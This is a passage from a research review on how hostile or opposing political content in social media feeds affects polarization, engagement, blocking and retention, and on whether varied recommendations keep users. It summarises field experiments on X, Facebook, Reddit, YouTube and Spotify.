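Piccardi and colleagues applied the same idea to people's own feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed, about 35 posts at a time, before it appeared on screen. One program picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 then checked each of these for eight attitudes:

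- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices that help one's own side
- support for violence against opponents
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other party

The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) gives calls to jail the other party's supporters as an example of the content they targeted. Before the feeds changed, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and roughly a tenth of all posts.

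The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In both, the feed stayed the same for three days and then changed for seven. One experiment, with 727 people, demoted hostile posts. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes would drop by 150 places, further than most participants scrolled in a day. The treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. The other, with 529 people, inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

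The table shows the difference between each treatment group and its control group, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

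The changes in warmth equal about three years of the American trend, and the researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The lasting gain in warmth could be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 points, and the loss between 0.2 and 4.8. Either result alone could be due to chance, but both together are much less likely to be, because the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because about three quarters said the extension had not affected their experience on X.

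The effects on anger and sadness did not last. In the final survey, the groups reported similar emotions when looking back on the week. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the change in warmth lasted. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello notes that the effects might fade or build up over time.

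In the 2024 preprint, the researchers found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes, reposts or replies. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people who were shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see. A platform that demoted hostile posts might lose some activity. But hostile posts did not draw more engagement than other political posts in the preprint's data, so the loss may have come from showing people less politics.

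### Hostility from the user's own side

The extension demoted hostile posts regardless of which side they came from, so a Democrat saw fewer insults from both Republicans and fellow Democrats. The experiment can't show which group's insults had made people colder.

The experiment that added hostile posts is more informative. The posts came from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, so those added to a Democrat's feed were mostly ones that X had recommended to other Democrats. Republicans may have written some of them, but the researchers describe the added posts as aligned with the participants' own attitudes. People became colder toward the other party after seeing more hostility from people they agreed with. This is good evidence that a feed can increase dislike without adding much disagreement, but we can learn little from it about how people react to insults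 from opponents.

Druckman and colleagues found that incivility from people's own side reduced polarization, in that it weakened attachment to their own party. Piccardi and colleagues asked instead about feelings toward the other party. Both results could hold, because someone who reads a fellow Democrat's tirade could feel colder toward both parties. The posts on X that Piccardi and colleagues studied also contained more than rudeness. A post claiming that Republicans plan to rig an election gives a Democratic reader a new reason to dislike them, whereas Druckman and colleagues' laboratory experiment was designed to change the tone but not the argument.

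"Insult" only loosely describes the posts the extension moved. A politely worded post could count as hostile if it called for keeping the other party's voters from the polls, rejected any compromise with their leaders, dismissed evidence in their favour and advised readers not to befriend them. A post that called a senator's tax plan moronic might express none of the eight attitudes. In an exploratory analysis, people felt colder toward the other party if they had seen a larger share of posts that expressed dislike of opponents, opposed cooperation or rejected inconvenient facts. The last two concern what the writer believes, and a calm post could express them just as well.

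### Hiding rude posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments, whatever their subject, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 users, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). People whose extension hid toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. They also wrote less toxic content themselves, which suggests that some incivility is contagious. In a separate survey experiment, toxicity made people curious, so users may spend time on an ugly argument without wanting more like it.

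Much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, did not find these effects. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers two randomised experiments with 200,000 users. The later one, in 2023 and 2024, used software to filter offensive posts and comments from the main feed. The filters reduced how much offensive content people saw, but did not change how much they took part, how often they visited or how much offensive content they wrote. Nextdoor users may see too little abuse for a filter to make much difference. Even so, the different results make it risky to assume that hiding abuse would drive users away from every platform or make them more polite.

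An experiment on Bluesky, a network similar to X, also suggests that a feed can be calmer without being less enjoyable. Researchers gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed showed less from the accounts that engagement-based ranking usually amplifies, without selecting for a range of political views, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their experience of the platform.

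Hiding abuse may have a downside for the people it is meant to protect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) again hid toxic content, for six weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit. They analysed 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The extension hid content if software predicted that at least a third of readers would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. In the control group, some people had nothing hidden, and others had a similar amount of randomly chosen content hidden.

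Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD when users saw less toxicity, contrary to what intuition suggests. On the clinical scales, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so a shorter feed alone does not explain the increase. The results were similar during the 2024 campaign and in the summer of 2025. More than half of those who enrolled did not remain in the analysis, but the researchers found no sign that the treatment affected who dropped out.

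The researchers think the most likely explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, and hiding them also hides what those people are arguing about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics rather than personal ties. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. As in Piccardi and colleagues' study, a filter that ignored political side removed many attacks by allies.

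The rise in anxiety and depression doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that people on X reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, while the mental health surveys asked about symptoms over two weeks. Their study also demoted only political hostility, so a friend's rude joke would have stayed in place. The 2026 paper doesn't report whether hiding toxic posts changed feelings about the other party, because the researchers reserved the political results for a separate publication.

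### Are people ruder when they cross party lines?

If disagreement itself provoked abuse, people who comment on both sides' channels should be ruder than those who stay on one side. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared the two groups using 1.85 million comments on videos about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris from 160 political channels. The comments came from the two weeks after the presidential debate of 10 September 2024, and software scored each one's toxicity from 0 to 1.

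| Channels a person commented on | Share of commenters | Share of comments | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal only | 60.8% | 49.6% | 0.252 |
| Conservative only | 27.7% | 17.4% | 0.215 |
| Both | 11.5% | 33.0% | 0.247 |

People who commented on both liberal and conservative channels were about as toxic as those who stayed on liberal channels and somewhat more toxic than those who stayed on conservative ones. The two groups that stayed on one side had a combined average toxicity of about 0.242, compared with 0.247 for people who crossed. This difference is trivial because the typical spread between comments is more than 0.2. Crossing party lines was associated with neither unusual rudeness nor the unusual civility that people who hope for debate between the sides might expect.

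But Lee and Kim grouped people by where they commented, not by their own politics. A liberal who comments only on Fox News, to insult its viewers, counts as a "conservative only" commenter. Among people who repeatedly wrote highly toxic comments and commented only on conservative channels, 30% mainly attacked conservatives. The averages for people who commented on both liberal and conservative channels also combine what they wrote on each side, so we can't tell from them whether the same person is ruder among opponents.

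Lee and Kim define "partisan warriors" as people who attack the other side on its own channels, but their count may include people who never did. They applied the label to 93.6% of the repeatedly toxic commenters who used both sides' channels. To qualify, a commenter in this group only had to attack one side clearly more than the other, on any channel. For example, someone who insulted Trump three times on liberal channels and left one polite comment on a conservative channel could be counted.

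The target of an insult may be more informative than its source. In a study of X reported by City St George's, University of London, posts mentioning political opponents were consistently more toxic than posts mentioning allies. This is compatible with the YouTube averages, because people can insult opponents without leaving their own side's channels. Audiences sometimes reward these insults with likes. On conservative channels, toxic comments about Harris received 2.7 times as many likes as toxic comments with no clear target, but toxic comments about Trump got no such increase on liberal channels. The channel also predicted the presence of "partisan warriors" better than the toxicity of a video's title did, so a community's norms may matter.

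People can also add contempt to opposing content when they pass it on. Magrin, Kobellarz and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news*, studied 4,584 posts by public Facebook pages, most of them from around Brazil's 2018 election. On average, the pages' own text was most toxic when they linked to news furthest from their usual political line. One plausible reason is that pages share opposing articles to mock them. If a left-wing page does this with a right-wing article, its followers see the other side's argument with an insult from their own side attached. A study that classified the post by the article's politics would count it as opposing content and could attribute the effect of the mockery to the argument.

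### Does tone matter more than viewpoint?

Experiments that changed the amount of hostility in a feed have affected how people feel about the other side, while those that changed its political mix mostly have not. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi draws this contrast in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* and suggests that it helps reconcile the conflicting experiments. It fits Levy's finding that people offered opposing news outlets did not become more hostile, and Casas and colleagues' finding that readers reacted weakly to very partisan articles.

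But the experiments on viewpoint and tone also differed greatly in how much political content they changed. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment on Facebook added roughly one political post a day from opposing sources. On X, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so demoting the hostile posts removed around 15 political posts a day. A viewpoint experiment that changed as many posts might also have changed people's feelings. The two results are also closer than they appear. A shift of two points is a little under 0.1 SD by the earlier conversion, and Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out an effect of that size among Facebook users in general.

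None of these field experiments changed viewpoint and tone independently. Levy, Bail and colleagues, and Nyhan and colleagues changed which side posts came from but didn't control their tone. Piccardi and colleagues and both teams led by Beknazar-Yuzbashev reduced hostile or toxic posts from all sides. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings that could also add content, including constructive posts, but such rankings can change tone and viewpoint together. Separating the effects of tone and viewpoint would take at least four groups, each shown extra posts that were either civil or hostile and came from either their own side or the other.

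There is good evidence that partisan hostility in a feed makes people colder toward opponents, including when it comes from their own side. The evidence that ordinary opposing news does not have this effect is weaker but fairly consistent. It is plausible that tone matters more than viewpoint, but this has not been tested in real feeds. If it does, a platform that wants to add opposing content without increasing hostility should pay as much attention to how a user's allies talk about the other side as to what the other side says.

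## Do users skip opposing content, argue with it or leave?

Critics also claim that opposing content drives users away, which is true of some kinds of disengagement but not others. People open posts they oppose nearly as often as posts they agree with, but rarely like them. They comment more on posts they oppose, and some block accounts from the other side as soon as they see them. Researchers know least about whether opposing content makes anyone leave a platform.

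### Skipping opposing posts

Someone who reads an opposing post and moves on leaves no public trace, so researchers who count only likes and shares will miss that reader. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a copy of a social media site that recorded reading and approval separately. They ran one study in the UK, where participants got 100 posts by candidates in the 2024 general election, and three in the US, where participants got 120 posts by senators. Each feed had equal numbers of posts from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right.

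The site cut off every post after about 100 characters, and participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest. They could also like or share each post. The site shuffled the posts for each person and showed random numbers of likes and shares, so neither the order of posts nor their apparent popularity favoured one side. After two minutes of scrolling, participants placed themselves on a left–right scale. The main analysis covers 2,257 people in the UK and 1,039 across the US studies.

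Barrie and colleagues then compared people with different politics. People one standard deviation further to the right had only about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one, but nearly twice the odds of liking or sharing a right-leaning post.

The table converts these odds into approximate percentages for someone one standard deviation to the right of a hypothetical moderate who opens, likes and shares equal numbers of posts from each side.

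| Share of right-leaning posts among those the person... | All four studies | UK study | Representative US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | 52% | 52% | 55% |
| Likes | 65% | 64% | 76% |
| Shares | 65% | 65% | 78% |

A researcher who saw only the likes of this person in the representative US sample would conclude that three quarters of the person's political reading came from the right, when the actual share would be a little over half. Likes overstate how much people avoid opposing content because a like usually signals public approval, and people withhold it from posts they were willing to read. The result fits the earlier Facebook data, in which users were only somewhat less likely to click on opposing stories.

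Some people may have opened opposing posts hoping to find something to object to, though the site had no reply button. Readers who were scrolling quickly may also have missed a post's politics because they saw only its first 100 characters. In experiments where people choose between news sources with obvious leanings, they often prefer their own side. Barrie and colleagues accept that avoidance could be greater on a real platform, where account names and pictures make a post's side clearer.

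### Arguing with opposing posts

Comments follow a different pattern from likes. Daniel Mochon of Tulane University and Janet Schwartz of Duke University (2024) found that people often engage more with content that contradicts their beliefs than with content that supports them. They call this the "confrontation effect". According to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*, they showed political posts to more than 500,000 Americans on Facebook as part of their research.

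In the first three studies that Dolan (2024) describes in *The confrontation effect revealed*, Mochon and Schwartz bought Facebook advertisements for and against gun control, Obamacare and President Trump, and showed them to liberals and conservatives. On all three subjects, people were more likely to click and comment on the posts they opposed. In some cases, they were four times more likely to engage with a post they opposed than with one they agreed with.

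Most people could still be skipping opposing content at a ratio like this. If one person in 1,000 responds to an agreeable advertisement and four in 1,000 respond to an opposing one, 996 still scroll past the opposing one. Facebook's advertising system also helps determine who in a target group sees an advertisement. If it selected people who seemed likely to respond, those who saw the opposing advertisements may have been unusually argumentative.

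Online experiments avoided that problem. In one with 1,001 people, vegetarians and meat-eaters were both more likely to comment on a tweet that conflicted with their diet. Another, with 803 people, found the same effect for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines but not smartphone brands. Threat also increased engagement. In a further Facebook study, opponents engaged more with posts that called for action on gun laws than with posts that gave information.

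Mochon and Schwartz attribute the effect to outrage, which the journal's summary describes as a mixture of anger and disgust in which people condemn others (OBHDP, 2024). In their last experiment, 400 people saw tweets by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and only some could comment. Among people who saw a tweet from the side they opposed, those who could comment felt less outraged afterwards than those who could not. People may therefore reply partly to relieve an unpleasant feeling.

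In an experiment with 802 people, some could comment on a tweet about vaccines, while others could choose to see more from its author. Tweets that opposed participants' views drew more comments, but fewer people chose to see more from the person who posted them. This is the clearest evidence that engagement doesn't mean users welcome the content. Comments like these could contribute to the reply loop proposed for X.

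*Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias* (Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere, 2023) found the same split between reading and replying in experiments where German students rated comments about alternative medicine. 118 students were randomly assigned to rate either how much they wanted to read more about each comment or how much they wanted to reply to it, on a four-point scale. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement with a comment, interest in reading fell by 0.27 points and interest in replying rose by 0.20.

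In another of the experiments, 96 students wrote 553 replies, and emotional language in a comment made no clear difference to whether they answered it. Their opinion of the comment's quality mattered more. They were especially keen to answer opposing comments they considered poor. When they considered a comment good, disagreeing with it made no difference to their interest in answering. A platform might therefore start fewer arguments by choosing better opposing posts, but it couldn't rely on readers to recognise them, because people tend to judge opposing arguments as weak.

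Students were more eager to contradict opposing comments when most of the other comments agreed with them. Opinions also became slightly more extreme in this group, although that could easily be due to chance. A few opposing posts in a mostly like-minded feed would create a similar situation. But the analysis included only 106 students, just 20 of whom faced mostly opposing comments, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen on a platform.

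*Engaging to Oppose* (Noh and Soroka, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of observational data, more than 250 million comments posted over ten years on South Korea's largest news aggregator. People who wrote hostile comments were more likely to comment on stories that opposed their views. The data can't show whether the stories made them hostile or whether hostile people went looking for something to attack.

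### Avoiding bad news about one's own side

People who readily argue with opponents may still say little when the news is bad for their own side. D'Amico and Tabellini (2024), in *Disengaging from Reality*, studied this on the discussion site Reddit during the 2016 presidential campaign. Reddit didn't personalise the posts within a forum at the time, so everyone who visited its main politics forum could see the same news. Differences in what people commented on therefore came from their own choices.

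The researchers inferred users' politics from the forums where they commented, identifying 20,725 Trump supporters, 5,740 Clinton supporters and 44,879 independents. For each of four scandals, they calculated the share of each user's Reddit comments that appeared in political forums, and compared how this share changed among partisans and independents.

The largest scandal for Trump was the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he made lewd comments about women. The next day, his supporters' share of political comments had fallen by 7 percentage points relative to independents, or 17.5% of its average of about 40%. Clinton's supporters became more active in political forums, and the pattern reversed when a scandal was about her.

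| Scandal | Change among the candidate's supporters | Change among the opponent's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Democratic Party emails (Clinton) | −21% | +12% |
| FBI documents on Clinton's emails | −8% | +3% |
| *Access Hollywood* tape (Trump) | −17.5% | +15.3% |
| FBI reopens the Clinton email investigation | −7% | +13.3% |

Supporters avoided political discussion in general, including posts unrelated to the scandal, and turned to subjects such as sport and financial news. The number of political comments changed less than their share of all comments, which suggests that people changed the subject rather than leaving Reddit. The effects nearly always disappeared within a week.

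Users may comment less on bad news about their own candidate partly because those comments get less approval. They received fewer likes, after subtracting dislikes, than the average comment, while comments on bad news about the other candidate received about 70% more than average. D'Amico and Tabellini argue that people expect their allies to avoid an embarrassing story, which makes commenting on it less rewarding. Users who did comment on a scandal about their own candidate were more likely to bring up the opponent's scandals.

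Comments don't show what people read, however. D'Amico and Tabellini cite a study by Tyler and colleagues (2022), who tracked the web browsing of about 800 partisans during two of the same scandals. The partisans read more political news after a scandal about the opponent, and did not read less after one about their own candidate. Trump's supporters may therefore have followed the story without wanting to discuss it.

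A larger browsing study did find some avoidance. Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak, in *Partisan temporal selective news avoidance*, analysed nine months of web visits by 2,462 Americans. People ended their news sessions sooner after reading an article that was negative about their own party. Negative articles about the other party also shortened sessions, so part of the effect may be a reaction to unpleasant political news of any kind.

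The two parties also reacted differently to several days of bad headlines, according to *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026). Democrats read less about politics and economics and more about lighter subjects, while Republicans read slightly more news overall, mainly from conservative outlets. The data come from 2019, when the first impeachment of Donald Trump dominated the news, so the difference may reflect that year's events.

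These findings need not conflict with the confrontation effect. A tweet from an opponent gives readers a claim to refute and a person to blame, whereas a recording of their own candidate gives them much less to argue with. If this explanation is right, adding opponents' opinions to a feed will start arguments, while adding damaging facts will make people change the subject. Nobody has compared the two kinds of content in the same feed.

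### Blocking and unfollowing

Some people cut off opponents before seeing any of their posts in their feed. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) created ten human-looking accounts. They presented half as favouring the Democrats and half as favouring the Republicans, and had each occasionally repost news from outlets on its side. They then had the accounts follow about 2,000 randomly assigned Twitter users and observed how those users responded.

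Most users tolerated a follower from the other party, but they were about 12 times more likely to block one than a follower from their own party. Judging from the published figures, roughly 6% blocked an account from the other party, compared with 0.5% for their own. A second experiment with about 4,000 users added politically neutral accounts. Users were about four times more likely to block the other party's accounts than neutral ones, or roughly 9% compared with 2%.

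In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times more likely to block an account from the other party than one from their own, and Republicans were about three times more likely. But in a survey experiment where 606 Twitter users saw profiles without posts, the researchers found no clear difference between the parties. They think Democrats on Twitter were reacting not just to the party label but also to what the Republican accounts shared, which may have been more slanted or of lower quality. This indirectly supports choosing opposing sources carefully.

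An important motive for blocking was to avoid seeing anything the account posted. For a platform that wants to diversify feeds, a block is a bigger setback than a skipped post because it removes all of that person's later posts, including ones the user might have liked.

Existing relationships are probably harder to break. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) reviews earlier work in which Twitter users were much less likely to unfollow people who followed them back. Mutual following may make people feel closer, or it may indicate that they already know each other. The paper also cites evidence that liberals report more political unfriending than conservatives, and that people say they would be more willing to unfollow or block a friend from the other party for posting misinformation. However, that study asked about an imaginary friend, and people may be more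 patient with a real one.

*Integrated or Segregated?* (2024) examined what Reddit users did after an exchange with someone from the other party. Left-wing users were less likely than others to become more active in the other side's forums, and so were people who mainly used very partisan forums.

None of these studies added opposing posts to people's feeds and then counted how many friends those people dropped. The Twitter experiments come closest, but being followed by a stranger may seem more intrusive than seeing a stranger's post in a feed, because the follower has singled the user out and the user may expect harassment.

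### Withdrawing from politics

The best-known evidence that disagreement makes people withdraw comes from offline life. In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002), Diana Mutz used American survey data and found that people whose acquaintances often disagreed with their political views were less likely to take part in politics than people whose acquaintances mostly shared those views.

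Mutz proposed two explanations. People who hear good arguments on both sides may become less sure of their own view and so less motivated to act on it. People may also keep quiet to protect relationships with those who disagree. The first could apply to any feed with persuasive opposing content, but the second should apply mainly to posts from friends and relatives.

Later research has not supported a general effect of exposure to disagreement on political participation. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cross-Cutting Exposure on Political Participation* (2019), Matthes, Knoll and colleagues combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation between exposure to disagreement and participation was 0.002, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.05. Even a correlation of −0.04 would account for less than 0.2% of the differences in participation between people.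 The result was similar for disagreement from personal contacts and from the media, and for online and offline participation.

This is much stronger evidence than any single survey, and it makes it unlikely that people who encounter disagreement withdraw much on average. But the average could be near zero because disagreement makes some people go quiet and others more active. Participation also includes activities such as voting and campaigning, so a person could stop arguing on Facebook without becoming less active by these measures.

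How others respond may matter more than the disagreement itself. Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Negative Feedback Fuels Hate Speech*, analysed 25 million comments on South Korean news stories from the 2022 presidential campaign. After receiving negative feedback, people wrote fewer comments without hate speech. If much of that feedback comes from opposing readers, showing posts to more of these readers could discourage some civil contributors. But Ryu and Lee did not assign the feedback at random, so it may not have caused the drop.

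In the experiment by Buder and colleagues, students who saw mostly opposing comments were no less inclined to reply overall than other students, but they were less focused on contradicting people who disagreed with them. That group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in willingness to reply.

### Leaving the platform

Feed experiments mostly recorded time and activity over weeks or months. When Facebook reduced like-minded posts, time on the site did not detectably change. Hiding toxic posts reduced use of some platforms, but this removed content and did not add opposing views. There is no good evidence that opposing posts make people use a platform less, although few experiments have added many such posts from strangers.

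Some of the most relevant evidence on people who leave comes from a study of newspaper readers. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed the registered readers of a major European paper for 40 weeks. They studied polarizing articles, meaning ones that took one side of a political issue or used emotional "us versus them" language. To isolate their effect, Yan and Miller looked for changes in exposure that readers had not caused.

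One source of change was the newspaper's own output. If it published more polarizing articles about the economy, regular readers of economic news would encounter more of them. These increases led readers to spend more time on the site but did not increase subscriptions. The other source was a national election, which made politics more important to readers in the newspaper's home country than to those in a neighbouring country with the same language. During the election, polarizing content made people less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel.

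One extra click on an article with "us versus them" language reduced a reader's chance of subscribing that week by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. The average chance was only 0.63%, so a typical reader's chance could not fall that far. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The result also shows that people could spend more time on a company's site while the company was losing paying customers.

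Many polarizing articles support the reader's own side, so they are not the same as opposing articles. Yan and Miller found no sign that the effects on time and subscriptions depended on readers' politics. When the newspaper published more content from the side opposite a reader's usual preference, the reader consumed more of it. This suggests that subscribers disliked partisan conflict more than opposing views. However, readers of a respected newspaper may be more open to both sides than the average user of a free social network.

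Account closure is harder to study from outside a platform. Many researchers rely on desktop panels, groups of volunteers whose computers record the websites they visit. If a volunteer's recorded visits to Facebook stop, they may have deleted their account, switched to the phone app or gone on holiday. Volunteers who are fed up with a changed feed may also uninstall the researchers' software.

Account closures may also be too rare for most experiments to detect a change in them. Suppose 1% of users close their accounts over three months, and opposing posts raise this to 1.1%. An experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a platform with 200 million users, the same increase would mean 200,000 extra closures. A company could run such a test on its own users, but a typical academic study has only a few thousand participants.

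| Outcome | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an item | People open opposing posts slightly less often than agreeable ones, and like or share them much less | Strong for likes and shares, moderate for opening |
| Arguing | People comment more on opposing posts, especially about issues they consider important | Moderate, with little evidence on how many people do it |
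| Avoiding bad news | People comment less on politics for about a week after bad news about their side | Moderate for commenting, mixed for reading |
| Cutting a tie | People block strangers from the other side more often, though most don't block them | Strong for strangers on Twitter, weak for friends |
| Withdrawing from politics | No average effect on participation | Moderate, because opposite reactions may cancel out |
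| Using the platform less | No clear effect of opposing content | Weak |
| Closing an account | Unknown | Very weak |

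## Does a more varied feed keep users longer?

People who build recommender systems often claim that diversity keeps users on a platform. Most of their evidence comes from music, film and video services, where diversity means a variety of topics. Variety may help a little on these services, but we can infer almost nothing from this evidence about the effect of adding political views that users oppose.

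### Why variety might help

A system that learns only from past behaviour tends to recommend more of the same, which can bore people. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe this as a closed feedback loop. Suppose someone watches a few home improvement videos. The system shows her more of them, and she can react only to what she sees. Her reactions confirm an interest in home improvement but provide no information about astronomy, so astronomy videos stay out of her feed even if she would love them.

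"Exploration" breaks the loop by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. Su and colleagues at Google do this by replacing each video's predicted score with a random draw from the range of plausible scores. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that a user will finish a familiar kind of video, give or take 1 point, and a 25% chance for an unfamiliar kind, give or take 10. Ordinary ranking always puts the familiar video first. With random draws, the unfamiliar one ranks first about three times in ten, and the user's reaction improves the next estimate.

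People may also narrow their choices on their own. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users who can't know how much they will enjoy something until they try it. Someone who enjoys *John Wick* learns more about whether she'll like its sequel than whether she'll like an unrelated film, so the sequel becomes the safer choice. In this model, recommendations widen what people watch by giving them information about unfamiliar films, but more varied viewing doesn't always leave them better off.

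### Varied listeners stay longer on Spotify

The best-known evidence on retention comes from *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020). The researchers mapped songs so that those often appearing in the same playlists were close together, then measured how spread out each person's listening was on the map. They called people with varied listening "generalists" and people with narrow listening "specialists".

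They compared how tens of millions of users listened in July 2018 with what had happened a year later. The table shows differences from the average for all users, in percentage points.

| Outcome after a year | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers who had left | 30 above average | 5 above average |
| Highly active subscribers who had left | 3 above average | 7 below average |
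| Most active free users who had started paying | 3 above average | 38 above average |

These are large differences between people who played similar numbers of songs, so the amount of listening does not explain them. But Anderson and colleagues warn that variety may not be the cause. Someone who loves music may explore widely and keep paying for a subscription. A family sharing one account would also have varied listening and a good reason not to cancel. In either case, giving specialists more varied songs would not necessarily make them stay.

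Varied listening also seems to be a fairly stable trait. People's scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.56 with their scores a year later. People whose listening became more varied had shifted from songs Spotify chose toward songs they chose themselves. That could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, or that people use recommendations when they want more of the same.

### Personalised podcasts raised listening and narrowed it

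*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that directly tested the effect of recommendations on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try". One group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age, gender and country. For the other group, software chose podcasts based mainly on each person's music history.

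Personalisation raised the average number of podcasts played by 29%, although only from about 0.08 to 0.10 per person. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Among people who played at least one, listening was 11.5% less varied in the personalised group. This comparison is imperfect because personalisation also changed who listened, but Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar fall among people who would have listened with or without it.

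Together, the two Spotify studies suggest that personalisation raises listening in the short term, but they are weak evidence that it drives people away later. The podcast experiment did not measure whether people left Spotify, and its effects on listening shrank quickly once it ended. The link between narrow listening and leaving is only a correlation, and it comes from data on music listening, not podcasts.

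### Broader film recommendations had mixed effects

For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), Sun, Akella and colleagues changed the variety of recommendations on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. They first interviewed 17 users. Asked whether their recommendations had felt too narrow, 12 of the 16 who answered said yes, but most who gave an opinion about this were neutral, and some found a narrow list useful.

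The six-week experiment had 1,859 active users. One group got a new row of broad recommendations at the top of the home page. Another got a similar row with a slider to set how varied the films were, and a control group kept the old page. The researchers analysed users with narrow past tastes separately from those with varied tastes.

Among people with narrow tastes, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Those with only the broad row logged in 7.0 times, though this increase is less certain. Both groups still logged in more often than the control group during the three months after the experiment, when the slider was gone.

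People who already had varied tastes did not log in noticeably more often. Those with the slider saved fewer films to watch later, 0.69 per visit compared with 1.03 in the control group. After the experiment, those who had seen the broad row also saved fewer films and tended to give lower ratings. In a survey with 219 replies, people with the new features reported satisfaction at most 0.25 points higher than the control groups on a five-point scale.

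Broader recommendations may therefore help people whose viewing is narrow and hinder people who already explore. But the researchers compared many outcomes, so chance could explain some of the differences. The control group also had no new feature to try, so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from the appeal of a prominent new row or slider.

### Exploration on large platforms

Su and colleagues argue that ordinary experiments underestimate the benefits of exploration. If exploration turns up a good new video for one group, the system can then recommend it to the comparison group too. They therefore split a short-video platform's videos as well as its users, so that each group had its own catalogue. Over three months, reserving places in the feed for new and little-seen videos increased the number of such videos that reached a large audience by about 50%.

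To find out whether a larger video catalogue matters to users, researchers hid a random part of it from some people for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. A model predicted satisfaction from earlier survey answers. But hiding videos at random removes good matches as well as variety, so this doesn't show that people missed the variety itself.

In a six-week test of the random-draw method, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The feed also contained fresher videos, which the researchers consider another possible reason for the gain.

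Newer experiments also find small gains. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that occasionally inserts a random video into the feed and learns from the response. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a test on the shopping app Dewu that added products related to interests a user might have. *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (2025) covers a change to how a platform selects candidate items. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that encouraged people to return to images they had already seen.

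| Test | Change in variety or repetition | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
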